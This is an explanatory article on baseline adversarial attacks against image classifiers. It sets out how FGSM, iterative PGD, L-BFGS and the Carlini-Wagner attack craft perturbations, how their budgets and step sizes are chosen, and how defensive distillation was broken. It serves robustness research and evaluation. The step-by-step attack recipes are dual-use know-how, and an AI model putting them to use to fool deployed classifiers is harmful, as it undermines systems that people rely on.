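# The FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AdvGAN attacks as baselines: how they work and how their settings are chosen

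## Background: adversarial examples and what a baseline attack is for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The difference between the changed input and the original is the perturbation, and a method for finding a perturbation is an attack. Researchers often use three attacks on image classifiers as baselines, meaning known attacks that they compare with a new attack or run against a new defence. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM, 2014) changes the image in a single step. The Carlini-Wagner attack (2016) solves an optimisation problem for each image. AdvGAN (2018) trains a second neural network to output the perturbation.

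### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x). The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that one can read them as probabilities:

softmax(Z)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

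Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct. Swapping the first two logits makes the model's answer wrong and raises the loss to 1.41.

Training a network involves computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and adjusting them to reduce the loss. Backpropagation computes this gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and carries the same calculation back to the pixels, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Small moves in the direction of this gradient increase the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues,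 2019) points out that this does not guarantee a wrong answer, but wrong answers do go with a higher loss, so the direction is a sensible one.

Most comparisons with the three baselines use two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28×28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each photograph has 32×32 pixels with red, green and blue values, or 3,072 values in total. Researchers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so the smallest change it can store on this scale is 1/255, or about 0.004. Some papers keep the 0–255 scale, where a limit of 8 is equivalent to 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0–1 scale.

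### Measuring the perturbation

The field mostly uses three distances to define "slightly". The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, and a pixel in a colour image counts once however many of its three values change.

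If an attacker brightens one pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.3 and darkens another by 0.4, the L0 distance is 2, the L-infinity distance is 0.4, and the L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The table compares this change with three others to the same image.

| Change to a 784-pixel image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, by 0.3 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One pixel, from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
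| 25 pixels, by 0.5 each | 25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Every pixel, by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The faint change to every pixel is the smallest of the four by L-infinity and the largest by L2. An attack that keeps one distance small may therefore do badly on another, so a comparison between two attacks is of little use without knowing which distance each was built for. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that none of the three distances matches human perception perfectly, but they use all three because earlier work did.

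### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, which may be the full probabilities or just the winning class. AdvGAN can work in a semi-white-box setting, where the attacker needs the parameters only while training the network that makes the perturbations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends testing a defence against an attacker with full knowledge of it, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. A model that resists every white-box attacker also resists black-box attackers, but one that resists black-box attackers may still be vulnerable to white-box attacks.

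A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen wrong class, such as 8 for an image of a 3, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The smallest untargeted perturbation is therefore never larger than the smallest targeted one. The choice of target also matters. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Comparing one paper's easiest-case results with another's random-target results is not a valid comparison of the attacks.

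Attacks also differ in what they hold fixed. A fixed-budget attack starts from a limit ε on the size of the perturbation and looks for the most damaging input inside it:

maximise loss(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct class and x′ the changed image. FGSM works this way, and so does projected gradient descent (PGD), its many-step relative. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

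minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to the model misclassifying x′

The Carlini-Wagner attack belongs here. In both cases x′ must also be a real image, with every value between 0 and 1.

For a fixed-budget attack, researchers report the attack success rate at ε or the robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. For a minimum-norm attack, they report the mean or median perturbation size. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) notes that the median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. However, the median doesn't measure success at other budgets, and neither type of measure allows a direct comparison between a fixed-budget attack and a minimum-norm attack.

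The full list of distances from a minimum-norm attack is more informative than the median alone, because the fraction of distances below any given ε is the success rate at that budget. One run therefore covers every budget, while PGD needs a new run for each. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that, for 500 CIFAR-10 images on one GPU, a computationally heavy PGD configuration took about 18 hours at a single ε and a long Carlini-Wagner run took 55 hours. Testing four or more budgets with PGD would therefore take longer than the Carlini-Wagner run.

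In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to the minimum-norm view on security grounds. They argue that a real attacker who can change an image by up to ε has no reason to stop at the first wrong answer, and will use all of it to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong class. In their view, minimal perturbations are good for studying a model's sensitivity, but a security test should maximise confidence in the wrong class at a series of increasing budgets. This is a fair description of attackers, but it matters less when the question is only whether any adversarial example exists within ε, which a minimum-norm attack addresses directly.

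### The first attack on deep networks: box-constrained L-BFGS

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by changing a few words in an email. In 2013, their group used gradients to fool other kinds of classifier on MNIST digits. The three baselines descend from an attack published later that year in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make a deep network give an image a chosen label l.

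A condition such as "the network must answer l" is hard to optimise directly, because the answer jumps from one class to another with no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. For a perturbation r they solved

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the network becomes more confident in l. The solver was L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the function it minimises. "Box-constrained" means that every pixel must stay between 0 and 1.

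The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms, and its best value isn't known in advance. If c is too large, the solver hardly changes the image and the label stays the same. If c is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for one value of c, checks the label, raises c after a success or lowers it after a failure, and solves again, keeping the smallest perturbation that worked.

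The published description of how to choose c is confusing. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c that succeeds, and Wiyatno and colleagues describe trying larger and larger values until one succeeds. Both descriptions fit a formula in which c multiplies the loss. In the printed formula, c multiplies the distance, so the search should be for the largest c that still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner later moved the constant to the misclassification term, where a smaller c does mean a smaller perturbation.

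The attack worked on every network that Szegedy and colleagues tried. One was a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error of 1.64%. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square over 784 pixels, an L2 distance of about 1.6) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is a larger disturbance, but it caused no errors on the same network. The direction of the change caused the errors, and random sampling around an image almost never finds such a direction.

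The L-BFGS attack was slow because each image takes several complete optimisations, each with many passes through the network. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on a laptop it took more than 4 seconds per image for a small convolutional MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a larger CIFAR-10 network. FGSM took 20 milliseconds for the MNIST network and 180 milliseconds for the CIFAR-10 network.

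The difference is a nuisance for a few hundred test images, but it decides whether adversarial training is possible. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it, and these must be remade as the model changes. At 4 seconds each, one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images takes about 67 hours; at 20 milliseconds, it takes 20 minutes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the slowness of generating examples as the reason adversarial training had not been practical, and offers FGSM as the remedy. FGSM is less precise, however. On the same MNIST network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it needed perturbations about four times as large as those from L-BFGS.

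### The two jobs of a baseline

A paper that proposes an attack compares it with a baseline to show that the new method fools the model more often at the same ε, needs smaller perturbations, or takes less time. The result is reliable only if the two attacks are set up comparably. Cinà and colleagues complain that new attacks are repeatedly reported to outperform earlier ones under different models, settings and numbers of passes through the network. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under one fixed limit on computation and found that few did consistently well. Different implementations of the same attack gave markedly different results, and the team found five programming errors in the code of some attacks. A new attack can therefore appear better than Carlini-Wagner because the Carlini-Wagner implementation was poor or ran for too few steps.

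In a paper that proposes a defence, the defended model has to resist the baseline attack. Carlini and Wagner proposed their attack for this purpose, asking designers to check at least that a new defence resists it before relying on that defence. Passing this check is only a minimum, because a failed attack shows only that this method, with these settings, found no adversarial example. If the attack succeeds, anyone can check the adversarial example and confirm that the model is vulnerable on that image.

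Any attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness. The true smallest perturbation may be smaller than the one the attack found, and the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured accuracy. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this one-sided error with ordinary test accuracy, which a random sample of images estimates correctly on average. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the loss at the worst input within ε and the loss at the input the attack finds.

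On small networks, researchers can measure the gap between the distance an attack finds and the true minimum. They use exact methods, which either find an adversarial example within a given distance or prove that none exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did this for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. The proof finished in 38 of 90 cases. In those cases, the Carlini-Wagner attack found an average L-infinity distance of 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The averages are close, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the distance the attack found.

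Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran a similar check on PGD, using MNIST networks trained to resist perturbations. At ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of test images for one network, and the exact figure was 4.38%. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of images, and the exact figure was 48.98%. PGD alone would therefore have put the second network's robust accuracy at about 61%, when it was actually 51%.

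PGD is a strong attack, and nothing in these networks obstructed it. The gap can be far wider when the attack is weak or the defence happens to interfere with it. One common kind of interference is gradient masking, where the model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Uesato and colleagues re-tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 75% under the original kind of evaluation and below 10% under an attack that does not rely on the model's gradients. A model adversarially trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 47% under the original kind of evaluation and almost the same under the second attack.

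Default settings can weaken a good attack in much the same way. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) automatically tuned the loss, optimiser and step sizes of a minimum-norm attack, and found smaller perturbations when they used it to re-evaluate 12 robust models. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues go further and say an evaluation is of "very limited utility" if it uses only existing attacks without adapting them to the defence.

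*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test for whether an attack is too weak to evaluate a defence. The evaluator alters the defended model so that adversarial examples certainly exist within ε, then runs the original attack on the altered model. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure on the unaltered model is no evidence of robustness.

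## 2014 to 2017: the fast gradient sign method and its step size

FGSM came out of an argument about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave too much like linear functions, whereas the first suspicion had been that they are too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. If the linear explanation is true, a single gradient calculation is enough for an attack.

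### From a linear model to one gradient step

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by raising every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w). Each pixel then contributes ε times the size of its weight, so with n pixels and a mean weight size of m the score rises by

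ε·m·n

(The 2014 paper prints the perturbation as sign(w), without the ε, but the result requires it.)

On MNIST, with n = 784, a mean weight size of 0.02 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 0.25 × 0.02 × 784 = 3.92. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a score of 2.94, or a probability of 95%. The shift lowers the score to −0.98 and the probability to 27%. If the weights are all the same size, random changes of +0.25 or −0.25 to every pixel would typically move the score by only about 0.14, because most of the contributions cancel.

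The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so with the same mean weight, an ε of 0.064 would also produce a shift of 3.92.

A neural network isn't linear, but over a short enough distance its loss is nearly so. Write J for the loss and g for its gradient with respect to the pixels. Then

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·η

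This is the linear problem again, with g in place of w, and the solution is FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

The sign of the gradient is enough to maximize g·η under the L-infinity limit, because g·η is a sum with one term per pixel and the limit applies to each pixel separately. The term for pixel i can't exceed ε·|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when the pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. Moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far another can move, so even pixels with small gradients should move by the full ε. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, proves the same result with Hölder's inequality, by which g·η is at most the largest pixel change times the sum of the absolute gradients.

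An L2 limit works differently, because every change uses up some of a shared allowance. The best step is then proportional to the gradient:

x′ = x + ε·g / ‖g‖₂

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derive both steps from one formula that covers a family of distances. At the opposite end of the family from FGSM, the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, and the best step changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient.

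If the loss gradients at three pixels are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.05, FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes the pixels by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.095. This change has a Euclidean length of 0.173. An L2 step of the same length changes the pixels by 0.171, −0.021 and 0.011. Its predicted rise is larger, at 0.140, but it exceeds FGSM's limit of 0.1 on the first pixel.

Over an image with n pixel values, the FGSM perturbation has an L2 length of ε√n before clipping, which is 7.0 for MNIST at ε = 0.25. The L-BFGS perturbations that fooled a small MNIST network had an average length of about 1.6. FGSM will therefore compare poorly in any table of L2 distances, including those that compare it with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

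For logistic regression, the two-class linear model, FGSM is exact. With labels y of 1 and −1, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The logistic regression loss depends on the image only through the score w·x + b, and it always rises as y(w·x + b) falls. The perturbation that lowers y(w·x + b) the most therefore raises the loss the most. The sign of the gradient is −y·sign(w) everywhere in the box of allowed perturbations, so one step reaches the corner with the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. With ten classes or hidden layers, the gradient changes direction as the image moves, so the step only approximates the worst perturbation.

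### The algorithm and its variants

For one image, the attack has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Replace each gradient with its sign (+1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero) and multiply by ε.
4. Add the result to the image.
5. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.

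The attack takes one forward and one backward pass. Clipping matters on MNIST because most of each image is black, and a black pixel that the attack would darken stays at 0. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes an implementation in which clipping is optional. Without clipping, the attack can produce pixel values outside the valid range. The report's printed formula also omits the sign function, so implementing it as printed produces a different attack.

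Normalisation is another source of error. Many networks take pixels normalised by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which are 0.1307 and 0.3081 for MNIST. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a PyTorch tutorial, undoes the normalisation, takes the step, clips, and normalises again. Adding 0.3 directly to the normalised values would change the original pixels by only about 0.09.

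FGSM as described is untargeted. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the targeted form:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇J(x, target))

The targeted version of FGSM uses the target class as the label and reverses the sign of the step, which reduces the loss for the target and makes it more probable. Kurakin and colleagues choose as the target either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability. They prefer these targeted steps for adversarial training and testing, partly because FGSM uses the correct label, which can leave a clue in the image that a network learns to exploit.

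### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several kinds of model, mostly maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The table gives the error on FGSM examples and, where the paper reports it, the mean probability that the model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Data | Model | ε | Error | Mean probability of wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
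| MNIST | Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| MNIST | Radial basis function network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessed | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two values of ε are on different scales. The MNIST pixels ranged from 0 to 1, while the CIFAR-10 images had been preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 was a fifth of a standard deviation. Raw CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. If the preprocessing only rescaled them, an ε of 0.1 would equal about 0.05 on that scale. If it also mixed pixels together, there is no exact equivalent. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pixels therefore does not repeat the 2014 experiment and is probably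 stronger.

The ε in the paper's best-known example is also not on the 0–1 scale. With an ε of 0.007, FGSM altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, labelled it a gibbon. After GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers, 0.007 is the size of a single brightness level, which is about 0.004 on the 0–1 scale.

An ε of 0.25 on MNIST is 64 brightness levels, which is very large by comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by pointing out that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, with each one roughly recording "ink" or "no ink". A classifier should therefore still work when pixels change by up to 0.25 in either direction, a range of width 0.5, and people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

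This reasoning makes a large ε acceptable but gives no reason to choose 0.25 in particular, and results on MNIST depend heavily on the exact value. When Inkawhich ran FGSM on a small convolutional network, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 90.6% at ε = 0.1, 55.8% at 0.2, 32.5% at 0.25 and 16.5% at 0.3. Results also depend on the network. At ε = 0.25, the 2014 maxout network classified only 10.6% of images correctly, compared with 32.5% for Inkawhich's.

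### Whether linearity is the cause

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that takes so little computation as evidence for their explanation. They also moved a single MNIST image back and forth along the FGSM direction and recorded its ten logits. The logits followed nearly straight segments as ε changed, and the wrong answers held over wide ranges of ε instead of appearing in small pockets. The radial basis function network in the table also fits the explanation. It is far from linear because its units respond only near particular points in the input space. It made many mistakes but gave them very low probabilities.

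Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that a large εmn does not by itself make a model vulnerable. The perturbation's effect grows with the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary score w·x, provided the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The ratio between the two, which determines whether the answer changes, therefore stays constant.

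They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took an L2 distance of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both distances work out to about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square), so having 50 times as many pixels gave the attacker no advantage.

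Tanay and Griffin also built a dataset on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker can reach the decision boundary only by turning the right half visibly grey.

Enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding information, so the first test does not show what happens when extra inputs bring many new weak signals. Still, the two results together are enough to reject the claim that linearity and many inputs are sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin instead propose that the boundary between classes can tilt until it lies close to the data, in directions where the data hardly vary and the tilt does not reduce accuracy.

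Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In small models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition.

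Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% probability. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while the real photographs in a class extend in about 10 by the same measure. A set that extends in so many dimensions passes close to every image, which would explain why a small step reaches it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy.

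FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear over a distance of ε from the image, whichever explanation of the vulnerability is correct.

### Training on FGSM examples

For adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version:

½·J(x, y) + ½·J(x + ε·sign(g), y)

They recomputed the FGSM examples throughout training. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

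Adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean images. The test error of the original maxout network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version with 1,600 units per layer had a test error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with it. Training with random noise of the same size did not protect against FGSM, because the network had to be trained on changes in the harmful direction. The error on FGSM examples was 86.2% after training with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% after training with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25.

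The improvement was more limited than the drop in error to 17.9% suggests. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, it still gave the wrong answer a mean probability of 81.4%. FGSM examples made on the old network caused an error of 19.6% on the new one, compared with 17.9% for examples made on the new network itself. An attacker with the new network's gradients should do at least as well as one without them, so FGSM must have been missing some adversarial examples.

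Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, training an Inception v3 network on one-step targeted examples. They tested it with the same one-step attack and with a version that takes many small steps. Each pixel could change by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale.

| Inception v3 | Accuracy, unmodified images | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 29.5% | 0.7% |
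| Training on one-step examples | 77–78% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

Training had almost eliminated the effect of the one-step attack but had barely reduced the effect of the many-step attack. Testing this network with one-step attacks alone would therefore have made it look robust.

### Many small steps: the iterative method and PGD

The many-step attack comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, published a few months before the ImageNet training study. They call the untargeted form the basic iterative method. It repeats FGSM with a small step size α in place of ε:

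1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip every pixel to within ε of its original value, and to the valid pixel range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

On the 0–255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, so each step changed a pixel by one brightness level. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, or 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This rule of thumb lets a pixel reach the edge of the box with a few steps to spare while limiting computation.

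Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard method for constrained optimisation. The projection moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it, which for an L-infinity box means clipping. The method is still called "descent" when used to maximise the loss because this is the same as minimising the negative loss.

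Mądry and colleagues changed the starting point to a random position in the ε-box, so their attack shifts every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε before taking its steps. The attack can also restart from several random positions, in which case an image counts as robust only if every run fails.

| Attack | Data | ε | Step size | Steps | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any | ε | ε | 1 | original image |
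| Basic iterative method | ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | original image |
| PGD | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | random |
| PGD, for training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | random |
| PGD, for testing | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | random |

The step size and the number of steps together determine how far an attack can move a pixel. Forty steps of 0.01 can move it by 0.4, which is enough to get from the middle of the MNIST box to its edge. Crossing from one edge to the other takes 60 steps, so a run that starts in a bad corner may not reach the opposite side. On CIFAR-10, the 20 test steps can cover 40/255, two and a half times the width of the box.

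Implementations of PGD differ. In the library that Papernot and colleagues describe, the random start is optional. The formula in Chan's lecture clips each step to the range from 0 to 1 but not to the ε-box around the original image, so 40 steps of 0.01 could change a pixel by 0.4 even if the stated limit was 0.3.

### What the extra steps correct

FGSM calculates the slope of the loss once, at the original image, and then moves the whole distance ε as if the slope were constant. Suppose that raising one pixel by d changes the loss by 10d − 50d². The slope is positive at the original image, so FGSM with ε = 0.3 raises the pixel by 0.3, but the loss falls by 1.5, which means the attack has improved the network's answer. An attack that takes steps of 0.01 and recalculates the slope after each one increases the loss until d reaches 0.1, where the loss has risen by 0.5 and the slope changes sign.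 After that, d stays within one step of 0.1.

This overshooting is visible on real images. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked the ordinary Inception v3 with a single targeted step, its accuracy rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. A perfect attack could never do worse at the larger ε, because the larger box contains every image in the smaller one. With many small steps, accuracy fell from 1.8% to 0.7% over the same increase in ε.

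The choice of target accounts for part of that success. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16, one Inception v3 network had an error rate of 65% under FGSM, 78% under the basic iterative method, and 100% under the iterative attack aimed at the least likely class.

Taking a single step also limits which perturbations FGSM can try. Unless pixels are clipped or have zero gradient, FGSM changes each one by exactly ε, so it tries only one corner of the box. It always moves in the direction that increases the loss according to the gradient at the original image. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that point against this gradient. FGSM can't find these, but an attack that starts elsewhere in the box and recomputes the gradient at each step can.

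How much an attack loses by taking only one step depends on the network. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, FGSM at ε = 0.3 cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a better attack could lower it only a little further. The difference between one step and several matters more on networks with some resistance to attack. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples and then measured their accuracy under several attacks.

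| Attack on a PGD-trained network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

On MNIST, FGSM found errors on 4.4% of images, fewer than half as many as the 10.7% found by the strongest PGD run. That run needs 2,000 gradient calculations per image, while FGSM needs one. On CIFAR-10, PGD needed only seven steps to cover about six of the ten percentage points between FGSM and 20-step PGD.

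Mądry and colleagues looked for the point where more steps stop helping by starting PGD from 100,000 random positions around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, and so called PGD a "universal" first-order attack. Their evidence covers the networks they tested, not defences that distort the gradient, and even on their own MNIST network accuracy was still falling slightly as they added steps and restarts.

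At small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same examples. At large ε, testing with FGSM alone can make a classifier look more robust than it could possibly be. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. Once ε exceeds 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

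## 2016: the Carlini-Wagner optimisation attack

Weak attacks had also made defensive distillation look successful. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed this training method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from about 95% to about 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built their attack to find out whether distillation had made adversarial examples rare or only harder for existing methods to find.

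### How defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks

Distillation began as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept the two networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence. It divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

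1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it gives each class.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot and colleagues tested the result with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly picks the pixels that most favour a target class and changes them by a large amount. The attack could change at most 112 input values. They attacked 100 test images, targeting all nine wrong classes for each. At T = 100, the success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that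 FGSM's success rate on MNIST at ε = 0.3 also fell, from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

The defence's designers thought that distillation made the network smoother. They measured gradients up to 10³⁰ times smaller than before, and they showed mathematically that raising T reduces the slope of the probabilities when the logits stay fixed. But training changes the logits. If the logits are divided by 100, the network can produce the same probabilities by making them 100 times larger, and training with cross-entropy encourages this. Setting T back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

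If the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 200, 100 and 0, softmax gives the second class a probability of about 4×10⁻⁴⁴ and the third about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the third probability as exactly 0 and the first as exactly 1. The slopes of softmax are products such as p₁(1 − p₁), so they vanish too, and an attack that relies on them has no gradient to follow. FGSM, for example, takes the sign of a zero gradient, which is zero, and returns the original image.

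Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already shown, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, that a small modification to JSMA could break the defence on MNIST. They simplified how the attack chooses pixels and made it divide the logits by T before softmax, which restored the gradients. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed 45. Because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network, these figures don't show that distillation makes a network weaker, but they give no sign that it protects one.

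Using logits instead of probabilities is not enough by itself. One version of JSMA uses logits and also fails on distilled networks, because it gives equal importance to changes in every logit. It can reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even if that class has no chance of becoming the predicted class. A better measure compares the target's logit only with the highest logit among the other classes.

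### From a constraint to a penalty

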